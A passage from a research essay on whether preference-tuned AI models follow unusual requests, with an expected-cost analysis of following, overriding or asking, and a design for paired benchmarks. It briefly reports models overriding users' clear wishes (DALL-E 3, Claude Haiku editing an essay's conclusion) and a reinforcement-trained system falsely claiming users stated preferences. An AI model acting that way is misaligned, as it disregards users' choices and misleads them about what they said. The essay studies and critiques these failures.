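In the document, OpenAI also includes protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" in one of its three goals, which is the sort of motive that Guo and colleagues suspect. OpenAI explains in the companion essay that these goals are not direct instructions to the model. But under the rules, models should consider the plausible preferences of everyone involved, including OpenAI, when they interpret a request.

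The company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules. One reason it gives is that training can't cover the long tail of real use, where unusual requests fall.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic says it generally prefers to give broad principles and the reasons behind them, and keeps specific rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour. It grants that rules are more predictable and easier to test, but argues that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

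Unusual requests are often ones nobody anticipated, which is a reason to let the model use judgement, but users can't inspect that judgement. Someone who asks for an unusual picture and gets a conventional one can't tell whether the model judged the request to be a mistake or just defaulted to a typical output.

### Weighing the two mistakes

A small calculation shows how a model could choose. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the user means the odd part of the request. Suppose also that the harm to the user is 10 if the model overrides a real wish, 2 if it follows a slip, and 1 if the user has to answer a question. Only the ratios between these harms matter.

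| Response | Cost if the user means it | Cost if it is a slip | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the request | 0 | 2 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Override it | 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Following the request is the best choice here, and overriding it is by far the worst. If the loss from following a request made by mistake were 20 instead of 2, the expected loss from following would rise to 6, and the model should ask the user.

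For pictures, it is realistic to treat overriding an intended request as five times as bad as following a slip. A user who made a slip sees a strange picture, spots the mistake and corrects the prompt, but a user whose clear wording had no effect has nothing to correct. This happened to the artist who spent seven turns trying to get an asymmetrical picture from DALL-E 3.

The same costs give a rule for any probability. The table shows the best response for different chances that the user means it.

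| Cost of following a slip | Override | Ask | Follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 10% | 10% to 50% | above 50% |
| 20 | below 10% | 10% to 95% | above 95% |

A model should override a request only when it is very probably a mistake, and should ask about it only when asking causes little trouble. If the penalty were 2 both for asking and for following a mistaken request, asking would never be the best choice, and the model should follow any request with more than a one-in-six chance of being deliberate.

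Clear wording makes it more likely that the user means an unusual request. A prompt that gives a reason, such as "blurred, like a half-remembered evening", is unlikely to be a slip. Repetition is even stronger evidence. Suppose that after getting a sharp picture, 90 percent of people who wanted blur ask for it again, while only 5 percent of those who had made a slip repeat it. A second request then raises the chance that the user means it from 70 to about 98 percent, and the model should follow it even if the penalty for following a slip is 20.

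A mistake does less harm if it can be undone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to delete six months of promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any they need. A model can often make its changes to creative work reversible too, for example by saving an edited essay as a new file. Some mistakes can be undone only if the user notices them. The student whose conclusion Claude Haiku reversed during a grammar check could easily have undone the edit, but might have handed in the essay without noticing it.

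A model has more reason to check an unusual request before following it when a mistake could cause serious harm. If a nurse asks for a label with ten times the usual dose of a drug, even a 2 percent chance of a typing error justifies asking the nurse to confirm it.

Harm to other people changes the calculation more fundamentally, because it doesn't depend on whether the user is sincere. Suppose a pupil asks for a humiliating fake photograph of a classmate, and the harm to the classmate is 15. Following the request now has an expected loss of 15.6, while withholding the picture still has an expected loss of 7. Asking whether the pupil means it has an expected loss of 8, which is 1 for the question plus 7 for the 70 percent chance that the pupil does mean it and the model has to refuse anyway because of the harm to the classmate.

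Someone has to decide whose interests count before the model can do this calculation. A developer worried about bad publicity could assign a high penalty to every strange picture, which would lead the model to override more requests. To respect the user's agency, the model should consider the effects on the user and other people affected, and ignore the developer's embarrassment. People could still disagree about the numbers, since nobody has measured how much worse an override is for a user than a question.

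### The limits of asking

The calculation also assumes that one question is enough to establish what the user wants, but models are often bad at asking. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 29 percent of leading models' attempts to find out what users wanted led to answers that fit worse than generic ones.

Their own experiments compared ways of asking users what they want. Each simulated user cared about two to four features of an answer, out of 20 to 30 possible ones, and the system could ask five questions. One system was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how well the final answer suited the user.

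For one medical question, this system asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on checks, storytelling and preventing errors. Bose and colleagues state that none of these fitted any of the users, but their table lists error prevention among the preferences of one, an inspector. On competition maths problems, the system never changed its next question in response to an answer.

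This is probably because the system was rewarded only at the end, so it had no direct way to learn which questions had helped and settled on a sequence that worked tolerably on average. This resembles mode collapse, but in the system's questions rather than its answers.

Bose and colleagues' method first uses complete profiles of other simulated users to learn which preferences tend to occur together. If someone rejects a conversational tone, for instance, it infers that they may like formal definitions and asks about those next. The table shows how well each method's answers suited the users, on the same scale from 0 to 100.

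| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, five questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Learned correlations, five questions | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Asking five well-chosen questions improved on the average by only four to six points. The system trained with reinforcement learning roughly matched the average in medicine and maths but did clearly worse in the other two fields. These results favour good defaults over long questionnaires, at least for simulated users who answer briefly. Real people may be less consistent, and a small gain in the average score could hide a large one for someone with rare preferences.

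Checking an unusual request is easier, however, because the user has already named the feature. The model only has to find out whether "no punctuation" is meant literally, rather than search through 30 possibilities. The results are therefore weaker evidence against asking a single confirming question than against conducting an interview.

Even a single question can become unfair if users have to answer it every time. A photographer who likes blur would have to confirm it for every picture, while people with ordinary taste would never have to confirm anything. A model could store the answer within a project so the photographer only has to give it once.

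Training with simulated users can also teach a model to make up user preferences. When Bose and colleagues let the simulated users give fuller answers, a system trained with reinforcement learning began its questions with "You mentioned", followed by preferences the users had never expressed. The simulated users accepted these claims, and a real user who did the same could get an answer based on a made-up preference.

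### Following, warning, offering both or declining

A model that decides not to override a request can still respond in several ways. Following the request without comment is best when the wording is clear and a mistake would do little harm. For example, if a person asks for a blurred photograph, the model doesn't need to mention that most people prefer sharp ones.

A note of concern is useful when it tells the user something they may not know. If someone wants pale grey lettering on a white poster, the model can make the poster and add that people won't be able to read it from across a street. This fits OpenAI's instruction that models may "politely push back" while respecting the user's final decision. The model has to raise the concern in time, though, because a warning about the tone of an email is no use once the model has sent it.

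Offering both versions works well for pictures, because the user can take whichever they meant. If looking at a second picture counts as a loss of 0.3, offering both has a lower expected loss than following the request alone, which is 0.6. Offering both also helps people who don't know how much blur they want until they see it, and who couldn't have answered a question about it. If the service keeps these choices as training data, it collects comparisons on unusual requests. But two versions of a long report are a burden to read, and an assistant can't book a flight both ways and let the traveller choose.

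When a request would harm someone else, the model should decline openly, so that the user knows why they aren't getting what they asked for. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In the recommended reply, the model refuses and offers to help with a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at one person.

The model should be equally open when it lacks the ability to do what the user asked. OpenAI tells its models to be explicit about an instruction they can't fulfil and then to follow the rest. For the wine glass, the model would deliver the picture and say that the wine doesn't reach the brim. The user could then try another generator or edit the picture by hand, instead of rewording a prompt that was already clear. An image service that returns only a picture would need to add a step in which a model compares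 the picture with the prompt before the user sees it.

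## How to measure whether a model follows unusual requests

Variety scores can't show whether a model follows an unusual request, because they compare its outputs with one another and not with the request. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends a recipe with animal products by default but switches when it learns that the user is vegan. Its default answers could be nearly identical, and so score low on variety, even if it gives something different to every user who asks for it. Variety scores are also hard to interpret, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed with similarity thresholds.

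The number of distinct valid outputs doesn't show how often a model follows a request. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) drew 100 outputs per prompt and counted the distinct valid ones. A count of 30 could mean that all 100 were valid but many were repeats, or that 70 were invalid and the other 30 all differed. Someone who needs one valid output would get it every time in the first case but only 30 percent of the time in the second.

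### Building a paired test

A better test starts with people who want an unusual result, such as photographers, poets or teachers who need a worksheet with mistakes in it. They write the requests in their own words and explain what the output is for. Neither Guo and colleagues nor *Inverse IFEval* did this.

The researchers then write an ordinary version of each request, changing only the unusual features. "A street at night, heavily blurred" becomes "a street at night, in sharp focus". The ordinary version has to mention the focus, or it would test only the model's default.

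*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts for image generators: a neutral prompt, one that requests a stereotype and one that contradicts it. In the scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, the model followed 97 percent of requests for the stereotype and 54 percent of requests against it. It drew the stereotype anyway for 31 percent of the requests against it, so in about two-thirds of those failures, the default seems to have overridden the prompt.

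Before generating anything, the researchers and the requester list the requested features, how strong each should be, and what should stay the same. This prevents them from later dropping a feature the model handled badly, or from accepting slight softness when the request was for heavy blur.

They then give both versions to the tuned model and to a related model with less tuning. Ideally, this is the same model just before preference tuning, because a raw base model may not treat the prompt as a request. Prompt format also affects the results. Sorensen and colleagues tried three formats with each tuned model and kept the best result, so that an unsuitable format wouldn't make tuning look harmful.

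Finally, judges score one feature at a time without knowing which model made the output or what the prompt requested. Judges who compare two outputs should see them in both orders, because position can affect the choice. Dierking and colleagues also used both orders when they asked models to choose between two answers.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They show how often each model satisfied the request.

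| | Ordinary requests | Unusual requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Less tuned relative | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

Some unusual requests are harder to follow, and the 5-point gap for the related model without preference tuning estimates how much harder. Subtracting it from the tuned model's 35-point gap leaves 30 points associated with tuning. If the two models also differ in size or training data, those differences could explain part of the 30 points.

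Without the ordinary requests, we would see only that success on unusual requests fell from 80 to 60 percent, which could mean that tuning had made the model worse at everything. If the tuned model had satisfied just 65 percent of ordinary requests, the gap between ordinary and unusual requests would have been 5 points both before and after tuning, and a general loss of ability would be the better explanation. But tuning improved ordinary results by 10 points, so the gap grew by 30 points, and the 20-point fall understates the change.

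With 200 pairs of requests and one output for each version from each model, the margin of error on the 30-point effect is about 11 points either way, treating the four percentages as independent. With 50 pairs it is about 21 points, too wide to say much about the size of the effect. Percentages near 100 can also distort a comparison, so it helps to compare odds as well. Here the conclusion is the same, because the odds of success are about 13 times as high for ordinary requests as for unusual ones in the tuned model, and 1.4 times as high in its relative.

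Sorensen and colleagues used a similar control for general ability. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on tasks that require adapting to new information in the prompt, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On general-ability tests, it lowered accuracy in only two of 24 comparisons and raised it in eight, so a general decline in ability can't explain the losses on the adaptation tasks. But predicting someone's answers isn't the same as following a request, and the comparison measures the effect of all assistant training, not just preference tuning.

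Guo and colleagues' test of facial expressions comes closest to the invented example. They wrote 30 neutral prompts with a blank for an emotion, filled each blank with four emotions in turn, and ran the prompts on several generators. BLIP, which had no preference training, then scored how well each face showed the requested emotion.

| | Happy | Angry, fearful and sad, averaged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
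| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Flux Dev | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

DanceFlux, the more heavily tuned of the two, did better on happy faces and much worse on the others. BLIP may recognize some emotions more easily than others, but that should affect both generators about equally. The test is small, with one picture per prompt and emotion, and the scores aren't success rates. I still think this is good evidence that this tuning made the generator worse at following one kind of unusual request.

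### Cannot, or rarely does

A success rate of 60 percent could mean that the model satisfies every unusual request 60 percent of the time, or that it always satisfies 60 percent of them and never the rest. In the first case, a user who tries three times has a 94 percent chance of success. In the second, trying again never helps with the 40 percent of requests that fail. Sampling one output per request can't distinguish the two cases, but sampling ten or more usually can.

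A model that fails a request many times in a row may still be able to follow it. A model that complies 5 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row, and it takes about 60 straight failures to be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5 percent. A few successes may be accidents. If 3 percent of the pictures made for the ordinary prompt are blurred, a 3 percent success rate on requests for blur is no evidence that the model can follow them.

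Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, used repeated samples in this way. They asked models to change a text's reading difficulty, formality, range of vocabulary or length, and measured how far each rewrite was from the request. The best of four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The small model could evidently produce better rewrites than it usually did. But choosing the best attempt requires a reliable measure of success, which an ordinary user may not have.

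Another approach is to test whether people can get a model to recreate something it has already made. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, generated 554 images with ten models and gave people five attempts to recreate each one using the same model. Other people rated 60 percent of the attempts unsatisfactory, although the models could produce every target. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Automatically rewording the first prompt, without using any information about the target, achieved more than half of that improvement, so some of the benefit of trying again is luck.

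These failures don't necessarily mean that the model overrode the request, because the targets came from random captions and it's hard to describe any picture exactly. But researchers could use the same method with a blurred picture that the model had once produced, which would rule out an inability to draw blur.

### Who should judge

Reward models are unsuitable judges because they may share the preference being tested, as HPSv3 did. Language models can have a similar problem. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. An AI judge of personalization scored its answers 1.78 on average, compared with 0.81 for plain answers. (The paper gives the scale as 1 to 10, which doesn't fit a score of 0.81, so the order is more informative than the size of the difference.) The answers could have suited the user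 only by luck, so the judge was rewarding a personal manner or general quality.

To reduce this bias, Spohn and colleagues have judges rate narrow traits, such as how persuasive an answer is, instead of overall fit. They also randomly assign each simulated user to like or dislike each trait. If a judge overrates persuasiveness, the error raises a model's score with half the users and lowers it with the other half. A model that ignores its users therefore scores zero on average, however biased the judge is.

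Randomizing works less well for unusual requests because the unusual direction isn't random. A judge that tends to overlook blur will mark requests for blur as failures and requests for sharpness as successes, which creates a gap even if the model follows both equally well. Comparing the model with its less tuned relative helps, because the same bias widens the relative's gap too and mostly cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. Some bias will remain if the judge treats the two models' outputs differently, for example by overlooking blur more often in glossy pictures.

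Measurement should rely primarily on the requester's own judgment. Other people can tell whether a photograph is blurred, but only the person who asked for it knows whether it looks like the evening they remember. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compares rankings of language models based on individual users' preferences with the ranking based on everyone's. The average correlation was 0.04 with one ranking method and 0.43 with another. This large a difference suggests that the individual rankings are noisy, probably because each person judged few answers. Even at a correlation of 0.43, the average user's judgment would be a poor substitute for the requester's.

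Requesters can be swayed too. Heavy users in the essay trial were satisfied despite the loss of voice. So it's better to ask requesters whether the output does what they asked before asking whether they like it, and to have them check it against the list they made beforehand.

Requesters can't judge thousands of outputs, but they can judge a sample, and an AI judge can handle the rest if researchers first check it against the requesters' verdicts. *Inverse IFEval* raised its judges' accuracy from 88 to 98 percent, partly by using a different judge for each type of question. Researchers should report accuracy separately for unusual requests. If 90 percent of the checked outputs come from ordinary requests, a judge that is right about all of those and guesses on the rest could still be 95 percent accurate.

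### Strangeness nobody asked for

A model can also produce something odd in response to an ordinary request, which a test made up only of unusual requests would miss. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One cause was the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which gave creature metaphors high rewards. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of other modes. The metaphors also spread to responses for users who hadn't chosen the personality.

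Such a test would also reward a bad model. A generator that blurs every picture satisfies all requests for blur and none for sharpness, so it would rank first if researchers reported results only for unusual requests like blur. Vafa and colleagues note a similar flaw in their own measure, since a model that could make only one picture would always reproduce its target perfectly.

Chang and colleagues measure two kinds of error separately. Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but no more formal. The model raises difficulty by only 0.2 and also raises formality by 0.3. The first error, miscalibration, is the gap between the requested and actual change in difficulty, whether too small or too large, divided by the requested change. Here it is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The second error, side effects, is the unrequested change divided by the total distance the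 text moved. That distance is √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36, so the side effects are 0.3 / 0.36 ≈ 0.83.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce one or both errors. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training rewarded | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Low miscalibration only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Few side effects only | 1.46 | 0.03 |
| Closeness to the whole request | 0.29 | 0.16 |

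Rewarding a model for reducing only miscalibration or only side effects made the other error worse. The model with the fewest side effects had a miscalibration of 1.46, worse than the 1.0 it would get for returning the text unchanged. The original model returned the text unchanged for 13 percent of the prompts, which avoids all side effects but is useless to the user.

The gap between ordinary and unusual requests can mislead when researchers report it alone. Difficult texts are usually formal, so a request for a harder but less formal text goes against the pattern. Before training, side effects averaged 0.22 for requests that fit the pattern and 0.33 for requests that went against it. After training on closeness to the whole request, both averages were about 0.32. Chang and colleagues present the smaller gap as progress, but almost all of the narrowing came from increased side effects on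 ordinary requests.

Personalization can lead to similar trade-offs. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants that remember facts about their users bring up those facts when they shouldn't. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for restraint without a memory system and 38 with one called MemU. Another system, MEMOS, recalled facts best, scoring 78 compared with 49 for simple retrieval, but its overall restraint score was lower, at 42 compared with 56. A ranking based on recall alone would favour MEMOS. However, over half of the items measure how similar an assistant's answers are across questions, so the overall restraint score is partly a variety score.

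*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes similar tests of restraint, such as general questions that don't need a personal answer and preferences the user has told the assistant not to use. If a user often asks for blur in their photographs, an assistant with poor restraint might also blur their family's passport photographs.

### What existing benchmarks cover

| Benchmark | Ordinary or opposite requests for comparison | Less tuned relative | Unrequested changes |
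|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Dai and colleagues | yes | no | partly, with neutral prompts |
| Chang and colleagues | yes | only for their own training | yes |
| Sorensen and colleagues | general-ability tests instead | yes | no |
| Dierking and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Vafa and colleagues | no | no | partly, as overall likeness |
| Spohn and colleagues | yes, at random | no | no |
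| Hu and colleagues | no | no | yes |

None of these benchmarks uses requests from people who wanted an unusual result. Vafa and colleagues assigned goals to real users, and Spohn and colleagues simulated their users.

Researchers could run the full test with models that are already public. For images, they could compare Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its PickScore-tuned version, and for text, the Olmo 3 checkpoints before and after DPO. Testing either pair on 200 requests, each in two versions, with ten samples per version from each model, would produce 8,000 outputs. If the requesters judged four outputs for each request, researchers could check an AI judge against those 800 verdicts and then use it to score the rest.
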